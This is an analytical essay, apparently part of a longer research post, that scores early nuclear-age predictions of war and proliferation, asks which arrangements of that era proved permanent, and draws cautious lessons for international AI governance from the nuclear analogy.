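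Another reason on the list is the collapse of Soviet communism, which really was hard to foresee. But it can explain the absence of nuclear war for at most the last few of Russell's fifty years, because more than forty had already passed when the Soviet Union ended in December 1991.

### Snow's certainty

The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow made the most confident prediction, but accounts of it differ. Mueller reports that Snow said in 1960 it was a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) writes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The claims differ because a bomb could go off by accident without starting a war.

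Snow's own words, from a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York that December, are closer to Mueller's version. His prediction depended on what governments did. They could restrict nuclear weapons, which he said carried some risk, or they could carry on without an agreement on testing. If they carried on, he said, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and some of the bombs would be going off within ten years at most.

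It seems right to mark Snow's prediction as wrong, because by the end of 1970 no nuclear bomb had exploded since his warning except in tests. One could argue that the test ban treaty of 1963 met his condition and so prevented the catastrophe. But Snow reasoned that if enough countries have enough bombs, some are bound to explode through accident, folly or madness, and the treaty reduced neither the number of bombs nor the number of countries that had them. It left the superpowers free to test underground, their arsenals kept growing, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

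Snow's reasoning supports "eventually" much better than "within ten years". A 99 percent chance of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly risk of about 37 percent, and Snow had no evidence for a risk anywhere near that high. Nye adds that such arguments treat each year as a separate coin flip. Ten flips give at least one head 99.9 percent of the time, but leaders can learn from a bad year, which changes the risk in later years. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. That is plausible for wars that leaders choose but, as Nye accepts, it applies less well to accidents.

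Snow also predicted that twelve countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965, according to New Left Review. This is almost impossible to score, because a country may be able to make the material without ever trying. The same article reports an expert opinion that China would probably test a bomb between late 1962 and early 1964. The test came in October 1964, a few months after that period.

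### Hits and misses in *One World or None*

Part of Ivan Oelrich's introduction to the 2007 reissue, written for the Federation of American Scientists, assesses how well the book's forecasts and proposals have held up. He credits Ridenour with forecasting cruise missiles and the immense difficulty of missile defence. He thinks Urey was "right on target" about the fear and secrecy that the bomb would cause, and that the principles behind Gale Young's chapter on nuclear power, written when the world had four reactors, are still sound. He counts Einstein's proposal for a supranational army, which the United Nations still doesn't have, among the failures, and finds Szilard's plan for scientists to monitor armaments across borders naive. He also thinks events have shown that world government isn't necessary for dealing with nuclear dangers.

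Some of these aren't forecasts. Einstein recommended an army but didn't predict one, so its absence shows at most that he misjudged what governments would accept. Oelrich counts Condon's warning about what small groups could do with modern technology as a success because it is "frighteningly relevant today", but that doesn't make it accurate. Condon was right that a bomb could be hidden, and his warning may yet prove important, but no such group has ever set off a nuclear bomb.

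| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, 1945: the secret will last sixty years | Dated | Wrong: four years |
| Franck group, 1945: a rival bomb in three or four years | Dated | Right to within weeks |
| Franck group, 1945: rivals draw even in eight or ten years | Dated | Wrong on numbers, about right on technology |
| Franck group, 1945: an arms race unless there is international control | Conditional | Right |
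| Russell, 1945: Russia and Britain will soon start making bombs | Undated | Right |
| Russell, 1945: America and Russia will refuse to pool their weapons | Undated | Mostly right |
| *One World or None*, 1946: no adequate defence | Undated | Right so far |
| *One World or None*, 1946: several wary powers in shifting alliances | Undated | Wrong for the Cold War |
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | Dated, with an escape clause | Wrong |
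| Kennedy, 1960: ten to twenty nuclear countries by 1964 | Dated, hedged | Wrong: five |
| Snow, 1960: bombs going off by 1970 | Dated and conditional | Wrong |

The people who raised the alarm were mostly right about technology and about how governments would compete, but wrong about whether the competition would end in war. This matters for how far to trust them, because physicists had special knowledge of technology and very little of what leads to war. Their record also suggests that Mueller's list gives a distorted picture. He collects failed predictions, nearly all of them about war or the spread of weapons, and a list of failures cannot show how often the forecasters were right.

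### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. For a single event, the score is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

Suppose three people in 1950 had put the chance of a nuclear war by 2000 at 90, 50 and 10 percent. No war came, so they score 0.9² = 0.81, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.1² = 0.01. If there had been a war, the first would have scored 0.01, the second still 0.25 and the third 0.81.

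The method gives people a reason to be honest. If you believe the chance is 30 percent and say so, you can expect an average score of 0.21. If you say 10 or 50 percent instead, you can expect a worse 0.25. A campaigner who exaggerates to get attention can therefore expect a worse score, at least if somebody is keeping track. But almost nobody in the early nuclear age gave numbers. If Russell thought his three possibilities were 95 percent likely, he scores 0.90, and if he thought they were 60 percent likely, he scores 0.36. His wording suggests the higher probability.

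A single score still can't show who was right. If the true chance of war by 2000 was exactly 50 percent, the person who said 50 was right but would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. The person who said 10 would have done better if there was no war, and the person who said 90 would have done better if there was one, so the person who got the odds right could never have had the best score of the three.

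The absence of a nuclear war is some evidence about how likely one was. Peace was nine times as likely if the chance of war was 10 percent as if it was 90 percent, but less than twice as likely as if it was 50 percent. Someone who began by finding the three figures equally plausible should now give the lowest a 60 percent chance of being right, the middle one 33 percent and the highest 7 percent. The peace is therefore much stronger evidence against the view that war was nearly certain than against the view that the odds were even. Mueller's choice between amazing luck and overstated risks leaves out this second view.

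Many forecasts together are far more informative than one. A person who thinks that armed states can't avoid nuclear war should usually expect other things too, such as frequent wars between nuclear powers, accidental explosions, nuclear attacks on countries without the bomb, and a rapid spread of weapons. These forecasts are linked because they come from one view of the world, and most can be checked without waiting for the catastrophe. If someone makes twenty such forecasts at 90 percent each, about eighteen should come true. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that ten or fewer come true is about 7 in a million. With exactly ten right, the average Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

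The forecasts should share a theory but not depend on a single event. If all twenty depend on what Stalin will do and he dies, they are more like one failed forecast than twenty.

A forecast of how often something will happen has the same advantage, since every year tests it again. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) quotes a scientist who suggested in 1974 that people would have to expect a nuclear explosion that kills "a lot of people" every four or five years. At that rate, there should have been at least ten by 2026. If such explosions happened at random once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in 52 years would be about 1 in 30,000, so the estimate was almost certainly much too high. But if the true rate were one a century, the chance of seeing none in the same period would be about 60 percent, so their absence would not be surprising.

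### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

A self-defeating warning leads people to prevent what it predicted. If a doctor tells a smoker to expect a heart attack, and the smoker quits and stays healthy, nobody should count the warning as a mistake. But people who were simply wrong can use the same excuse. It seems reasonable to accept it only if the warner named the way the disaster would happen, people took action that blocked it, and records show that the action made a difference.

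The one-world argument fails this test. Einstein, Urey and Russell said that war would come unless nations gave up their power to wage it, but the nations kept that power and the war did not come. Suppose a doctor had told the smoker that only an operation could prevent death within ten years, and the smoker refused it and was still alive at eighty. The doctor would deserve credit if the warning persuaded the smoker to eat better, but would still have been wrong about the operation.

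Warnings about fallout score fairly well, since officials' private papers link public anger to the 1958 halt in testing. Kennedy's warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons are harder to score. In 1963, according to Nye, he foresaw up to twenty nuclear states within a decade. Sixty years later there were nine. In the meantime, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 members, and in the 1970s American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work on bombs.

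Mueller argues instead that most countries found nuclear weapons expensive and of little use, and would never have built them. Both explanations could be true, but of different countries. Canada could have made a bomb soon after the war and chose not to, long before Kennedy's warning. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs and then stopped under pressure. Kennedy deserves some credit for those two cases, but two more countries would have raised the total only from nine to eleven, so his figure of twenty was probably too high even for a world without the treaty.

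There is little evidence that anti-nuclear campaigning prevented war itself. A campaigner writing for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation was convinced that anti-nuclear organisations deserved "some credit" for its absence, but admitted there was no concrete proof. The campaigner's best evidence was that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had said so directly. His statement carries some weight, but a statesman talking to peace campaigners has reasons to be gracious, and minutes of a private meeting would be much better evidence. Russell claimed less in 1967, when he described what had been achieved in relations between states as "very little, but still something." One of his examples was a Soviet offer to transform NATO by joining it, which came to nothing.

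Even Mueller accepts that a healthy appreciation of the dangers led governments to adopt safer practices. If so, some warnings may have lowered the risk without removing it. Forecasters could make such warnings easier to score by giving two probabilities, for example a 40 percent chance of disaster if nothing changes and 10 percent if governments adopt a particular control. Later readers could then score the one that matches what governments did. Snow's prediction can be scored only because he came close to this, contrasting a limited risk with a certainty.

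### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when their forecasts fail. Over about two decades, starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and those who explained most things by one big idea did worst.

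Tetlock also went back to the experts after the outcome was known. Those whose forecasts had failed seldom said they had misunderstood the situation. Some said they had been almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off, that an outside shock had interfered, that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that they had made the right mistake, because it was better to err in that direction. Experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had been almost wrong. The experts who used these defences most also tended to change their minds least.

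UnHerd defends Russell as "almost right", which is convenient but could still be true. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Even if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had to believe him, and the Soviet leader would have had to order a launch within minutes. Suppose the chance of all that was as high as one in ten. That would be good evidence of a serious danger, but Russell had written as if one of his three outcomes was nearly certain, and a single one in ten chance in fifty years is far from nearly certain.

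The timing defence is legitimate if the error is small compared with the period of the forecast. Nobody should mark down the Franck group for being wrong by three weeks, or the experts on China for being wrong by a few months. The defence is much weaker if the event has still not happened. Urey expected war soon after the Soviet Union could make bombs, and more than 75 years have gone by. If a nuclear war broke out next year, it would show that he was right to fear one, but not that he had understood the late 1940s. What people recommended at the time also depended on the deadline. Russell was prepared to consider one or two wars to disarm other countries because he thought only a few years remained, but this would have been terrible advice if there were eighty years or more.

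Oelrich comes close to defending *One World or None* as right but early when he says that its contributors imagined a world more like 2007 than like the Cold War. The comparison is partly true, and more so in 2026, when there are three large nuclear arsenals and six smaller ones. But the contributors were advising readers in 1946 about the next few years, so a resemblance to the world decades later is mostly luck.

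The claim to have made the right mistake depends on the mistake's consequences. Overstating a danger doesn't matter much if it leads to a better safety switch. But fear of nuclear weapons also helped to persuade Americans to spend between $5 trillion and $10 trillion on their own arsenal during the Cold War, and Mueller blames it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified partly by the danger of an Iraqi bomb. People who thought the danger small should have to meet the same standard. Mueller calls a future Hitler with nuclear weapons a "wildly unlikely" prospect. If one appeared, he could say that he had never called it impossible, which is one of the defences on Tetlock's list.

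## Whether the choices of the early nuclear age proved permanent

Russell, Urey and Snow warned of war, but George Orwell also worried about a lasting peace. In his contribution to *Future of Socialism* (1947), a series in the American magazine Partisan Review, he considered three possibilities: the United States might attack while it alone had the bomb, several countries might get the bomb and destroy each other's cities, or everyone might be too frightened to use it. Orwell feared the last outcome most, because two or three vast superstates would then divide the world between them, with a ruling caste at the top and slaves at the bottom. He thought such societies "might remain static for thousands of years".

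If he had been right, the people of the 1940s would have decided humanity's future without a war. The same could be true of less sinister arrangements from those years, such as the rules about who may own nuclear weapons and who may order their use.

An arrangement can reasonably be called locked in if it has lasted, has resisted serious attempts to change it, and was not the only possible choice at the start. Long survival alone isn't enough, because an arrangement may last only because nobody has tried to change it or because nothing else was ever possible. The seven-day week meets all three conditions. French revolutionaries introduced a ten-day week in 1793, the Soviet government tried weeks of five and then six days from 1929, and both countries went back to seven.

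### Orwell's frozen empires

Orwell explained his reasoning more clearly in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article from October 1945. He argued that cheap weapons such as muskets and rifles had given ordinary people a chance against their rulers, while tanks and bombers favoured any government rich enough to build them. He thought that only three or four countries could afford the atomic bomb, and that they would most likely agree tacitly never to use it on each other. Neither a foreign army nor a revolt at home could then remove their rulers, and only slow changes in population might upset the balance.

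He was right that the great powers would avoid using the bomb on each other, though many physicists at the time expected the opposite. He was wrong about revolts. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons and had not been conquered when it broke up into fifteen countries in 1991, 44 years after his essay. Its weapons could deter an invader, but they were useless against voters in Lithuania or officials in Moscow who had stopped taking orders. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia.

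North Korea comes closest to what Orwell described, since it is sealed off from the world and has the bomb. However, the Kim family had already ruled for 58 years when the country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the bomb can't be what entrenched their rule. A government might still find a way to make itself permanent, but the Soviet collapse shows that a huge nuclear arsenal isn't enough.

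### The plan for a world authority

The experts who drafted the American plan for international control also worried about permanence. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wanted an agreement before the arms race gained such momentum "that it cannot be stopped". They were advising a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal agency that built dams and power stations. People usually call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two men. The other members, apart from Oppenheimer, were business executives. The group had expected only to list some options, but after about a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan.

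The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that a treaty could not work if it simply banned the bomb and sent out inspectors. Much of the same material and equipment can serve a power station or a bomb factory, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

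*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a further precaution, which was that the Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. This also meant that several countries would have a plant they could seize. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech presenting the American proposal to the United Nations, Baruch (1946) estimated that a government could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So even if the plan had worked perfectly, it would have given other countries some months of warning rather than lasting safety.

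Under the plan, the United States would have given up its advantage in stages, sharing the knowledge of how to build a bomb last. The plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee worried that sharing information before there was a treaty could help a rival. It estimated that disclosing the facts needed for a serious discussion could shorten another country's five-year programme by up to a year.

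It's not entirely clear how much Bernard Baruch changed the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add penalties, which the drafters had left out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could veto. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, he also left mining and refining to private companies and insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. His speech was vaguer. He asked for uranium to come under the Authority's "dominion" and left the form of control for later, though he did make a survey of the world's supplies one of the Authority's earliest tasks.

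Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, understood why the survey would be unwelcome in Moscow. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking the Soviets to give up both before it decided whether to continue negotiating.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a proposal that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans wanted controls working before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed before it discussed controls.

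The two sides' stated positions moved a little closer that autumn. Cables in historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, show that in November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested accepting permanent international inspection, and that Stalin approved within two days. One of their scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checks at all. By December, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. The veto over punishment was then the only major disagreement, according to Kihss's New York Herald Tribune report on the vote, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946).

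On 30 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss called the result historic. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no treaty followed.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than the time spent on it suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that war was the only punishment that could stop a great power from building bombs, and that a UN vote would hardly have decided whether a war began. The commission's report accepted that a grave violation might entitle countries to act in self-defence.

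### Was an agreement possible?

*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded. That may be true, but it is better evidence of what was at stake than of Acheson's chances. In *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), Oppenheimer thought Soviet refusal was an essential part of why international control failed, but he wanted Americans to ask why they had failed too. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that he blamed his own government for not approaching the Soviet leaders directly.

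Zaidi and Dafoe take the opposite view from Chace and call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. Stalin didn't want foreigners inspecting his country. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.

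Those who doubt that the United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed on international control of atomic weapons have the better of the argument. Stalin launched his crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, so Baruch's harsh terms can't have caused it. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This doesn't prove that Stalin would have refused a more generous offer, since nobody made one. But the American government was unlikely to make an offer generous enough to tempt him, and he would probably have refused even that.

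National ownership of nuclear weapons therefore passes only part of the test. It has lasted since 1945 despite serious challenges. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986 but couldn't agree. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning them, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. But if no real alternative was open in 1946, Truman's choice of Baruch wasn't pivotal, however much power he had.

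The arms race has partly reversed, though the drafters feared it would be unstoppable. The United States and Russia together now have about a fifth as many warheads as the superpowers had in 1980. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them all. Some researchers want to revive the drafters' idea of international control for AI, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

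### Who holds the American bombs

The scientists' movement won its fight over civilian control in 1946, but civilian custody of the bombs didn't last. The McMahon Act gave the finished bombs to a civilian commission. Truman refused the armed forces' request for them in July 1948, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force nine. By the late 1960s the armed forces held nearly all the bombs, although a civilian department still designs and builds the warheads.

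Zaidi and Dafoe argue that lobbying for the law left the scientists less time to think about international control, and that the fight pushed Republicans towards the military's side on both issues. If they are right, the scientists spent much of their best year on an arrangement that was largely gone within a generation. But an agreement with Stalin was so unlikely that the scientists may not have lost much.

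The president's control over the use of the bomb has proved more durable. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. A different rule was possible, because generals had chosen the date and target of the Nagasaki attack under a general order. Eisenhower later made exceptions, secretly authorising some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as when an attack had cut them off from Washington. Members of Congress have since proposed requiring a president to get Congress's consent before using nuclear weapons first, but none of their bills has become law.

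This comes fairly close to lock-in within one country. However, Congress has never made a determined effort to change the rule, and an ordinary law might be enough.

### The veto

The Security Council veto is harder to change because its designers required all five permanent members to consent to any amendment of the United Nations Charter. Each can therefore block the abolition of its own veto. Baruch tried to limit the veto in 1946 and failed. Members enlarged the council from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965 but did not change the veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto, which may embarrass that country but doesn't overturn the veto.

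The founders of the United Nations probably could not have done without a veto. The great powers settled its main terms at Yalta in February 1945, five months before the first nuclear explosion. When smaller countries objected that spring, the great powers made clear that without a veto there would be no United Nations. A narrower veto might have been possible. The choice had nothing to do with the bomb, although the countries with a veto later became the first five to test one.

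The rule also lasts only as long as the organisation does. The League of Nations required its council to be unanimous on most questions, which gave every member something like a veto. That rule disappeared with the League after 26 years.

### Inspectors and treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is what remained of the plan for a world authority. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version, which inspects and regulates nuclear materials but doesn't own the world's supply. By 1957, prospectors had found so much uranium that nobody could hope to control every mine. The agency grew out of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries nuclear technology if they promised not to make weapons with it. Some used what they had learned to make weapons anyway. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada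 had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has lasted partly because governments have let it change. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Governments then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, which each country can accept or refuse. Inspections still depend on the country's consent. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

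The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 might easily have been a complete ban. The American and Soviet governments disagreed over how many inspections to allow each year to check for secret underground tests. The Americans had come down to seven and the Soviet Union had offered three. They settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests and so needed no inspections. France and China didn't sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, and no country has tested there since.

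This is a good record, but the ban has hardly faced a serious challenge, because governments that wanted to test could do so underground. The decision to leave underground testing legal was less durable. The United States and Russia stopped testing underground in the early 1990s, and in 1996 most countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though it has never come into force.

The tests that Trump and the Russian government have threatened since autumn 2025 would presumably be underground as well. They would end a restraint that dates from the 1990s and leave the 1963 treaty intact.

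### Two classes of country

Of the choices made in the early nuclear age, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes closest to being permanent. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons for the time being, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India doesn't qualify as a nuclear state under the treaty because it first tested a device in 1974, and no other country can ever qualify because the cutoff date has passed.

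In the 1960s, India argued for a different bargain, in which the nuclear powers would stop making weapons in return for other countries' promise not to acquire them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead left the nuclear powers free to build more. Its members had a chance to demand better terms in 1995, when its original 25-year term ended, but they extended it indefinitely. Countries without the bomb have complained about their unequal treatment ever since, and the 2017 ban treaty was partly a protest against it. Any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

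But the treaty is easier to leave than to change. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it has nuclear weapons and isn't a member, so the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states is less firm in practice than on paper.

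The treaty is under more strain than it was in 1995. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. New START has ended, which makes the nuclear powers' promise to disarm harder to take seriously. Polls in South Korea regularly find that a majority want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Even so, North Korea is still the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

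### Nine countries instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might have to face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. About seven countries had them by 1980 and nine have them today, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any.

Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread had some basis. By October 1964, four countries had followed the United States in building them, about one every five years. At that rate, there would be about eighteen nuclear powers in 2026. Only five more countries are known to have built bombs since then, including South Africa, which gave them up.

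The small number of nuclear-armed states is one of the more encouraging facts about the period, but it depends on decisions that dozens of governments could reverse. Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium and the engineers to use it. If one country in East Asia built a bomb, its neighbours might follow within a few years.

### Decades and millennia

| Arrangement | How long it has lasted | Has it resisted serious attempts to change it? | Was a different choice open? |
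|---|---|---|---|
| National ownership of nuclear weapons | Since 1945 | Yes | Probably not |
| Civilian custody of finished American bombs | About twenty years | No | Yes |
| Presidential control of American use | Since 1945 | Only weak attempts | Yes |
| Security Council veto | Since 1945 | Yes | Perhaps a narrower veto |
| IAEA inspection without ownership | Since 1957 | It has changed | Probably not by 1957 |
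| Ban on tests in the atmosphere | Since 1963 | Hardly any attempts | Yes |
| Two classes in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1968 | Mostly | Yes |

Even a clear pass would be evidence of persistence only over decades, whereas Orwell had thousands of years in mind. An arrangement with a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year has a 67 percent chance of lasting 80 years but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000. An arrangement with an even chance of lasting 10,000 years would need a yearly chance of ending of about 0.007 percent. An arrangement that durable would almost certainly survive its first 80 years, but the less durable one would usually survive them too, so 80 years of survival favours the more durable one by only about three to two.

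Some arrangements of the early nuclear age have ended. Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons lasted about twenty years, the superpowers stopped testing underground about thirty years after the 1963 treaty, and the Soviet Union lasted 44 years after Orwell's essay. The arrangements that remain depend on organisations that could collapse or on treaties that members can leave. MacAskill's strong form of lock-in requires a way for people to keep their values in force indefinitely, which nobody in the early nuclear age had.

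People could still have affected the distant future without establishing anything permanent, if they prevented a war that would have ended humanity or caused a collapse from which it never recovered. That would be true even if every treaty they signed eventually failed.

The most lasting legacy of the period may be the knowledge of how to make the bomb. Governments can dismantle every warhead, but this knowledge would be very hard to erase and could easily last for thousands of years. It doesn't count as a permanent choice, though, because by 1945 the generation that feared the bomb had little chance of preventing the knowledge from spreading.

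## What each reading implies for AI

Knowledge of how to build advanced AI is spreading too, and people who disagree about what to do cite the same nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw on it for guidance. If the scientists of 1955 exaggerated, today's warnings may deserve less weight. If governments overcame a real danger, they may need to act early again. If the danger never ended, they need institutions that keep working for decades. Each inference holds only if AI resembles the bomb in a particular respect.

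### Torres and the false alarm

Torres thinks fears of extinction from fallout turned out to be overblown, and guesses that people are "making the same mistake" when they warn of existential risk from artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Torres argues that killing everyone is hard because some people live in remote places such as Antarctica, Siberia, the Amazon rainforest and the middle of the Pacific, but concedes that "a thousand failed prophecies do not guarantee that the next prophecy will be false."

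The lesson carries over to AI only if the two sets of warnings are wrong for similar reasons. The manifesto's signatories misjudged the spread of deadly fallout, which is a physical process. Fallout drifts with the wind, so remote places offer real protection. People who fear extinction from AI mostly fear a system that pursues its own goals and treats humans as an obstacle. Distance protects much less against a system that can plan. Torres's point still has some force here, because such a system would need a way to reach everyone.

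A single false alarm is also very weak evidence of how often such warnings come true. If you start with no idea of that rate, one failure lowers the chance that the next warning is right only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. Nobody should start as high as 1 in 2 for human extinction, but the example shows how little we can learn from one case.

The signatories also erred in the other direction by overlooking the smoke that could starve billions of people. Someone who learns from 1955 to doubt claims of extinction should also learn that experts can miss the main way a technology would kill. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would justify most of the precautions that people now propose against extinction.

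Expert reassurance has failed too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a chain reaction. This is also a single case, but it is about as good a precedent as Torres's.

The atomic scientists were mostly right about technology and wrong about whether it would lead to war. Many warnings about AI concern the technology itself, such as whether people can control very capable systems. On that record, these warnings deserve more trust than Urey's forecast of war. But the physicists had a well-tested theory of the nucleus, and nobody has an equally good theory of what a trained AI system will do. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the risk of AI accidents as subtler and more dependent on theory than the danger of a bomb.

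In Mueller's version of the false alarm, people exaggerated the chance of war. Even those who reject his version can learn from it that alarm can cause harm. Zaidi and Dafoe list American generals, journalists and intellectuals who wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Anyone who believes that a rival will have an unbeatable AI within a few years can reason the same way. A government might rush its own project or attack the rival's, and if the rival was further from such an AI than believed, it would have done so needlessly.

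### Early agreement

The view that humanity survived a turning point suggests acting on AI before the danger fully develops. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year.

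A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check the developers' work; and the public is confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

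Guterres and Burnham are in almost as much of a hurry as the one-worlders were, but are asking for far less. The Acheson–Lilienthal report would have given a world authority every dangerous nuclear plant. The 2026 proposals leave AI systems with the companies that build them, so an agreement would be easier to reach but would protect people less. Even modest nuclear agreements took a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency came twelve years after Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty nearly twenty-three, so reaching an agreement on AI within a year would be very fast.

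The nuclear case supports early control of AI only if early control of the bomb had a fair chance of working. It probably didn't, because Stalin would very likely have refused any offer. The measures that did help, such as the test ban, came later and were narrower. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT, the American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arms, as encouraging because they showed that bitter rivals could cooperate. These lessons are reasonable, but they support patient bargaining over limited measures better than a grand settlement at the start.

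Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period as something like a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore recommend studying how people made their decisions. Guterres and Burnham can take some encouragement from this history, because proposals that would normally look naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But much of the support was shallow, and some officials backed international control only as long as the United States gave up nothing important.

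One reason was that many American officials expected to keep their lead for years. According to a joke in wartime Washington, the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. A government that expects to stay ahead in AI has the same reason to refuse limits, and it may be just as wrong about its lead. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump brought together technology executives in September 2026, and that they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The agreement doesn't rule out a treaty, but it falls far short of what Guterres wants.

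Experts can also misjudge how well politicians have understood them. Bohr left his 1944 meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but he had mainly given the impression that he might be a security risk. AI developers now have much better access to politicians. Burnham talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, two days before his statement. Unlike Bohr, however, these executives have products to sell and would be subject to any rules that came out of the conversation.

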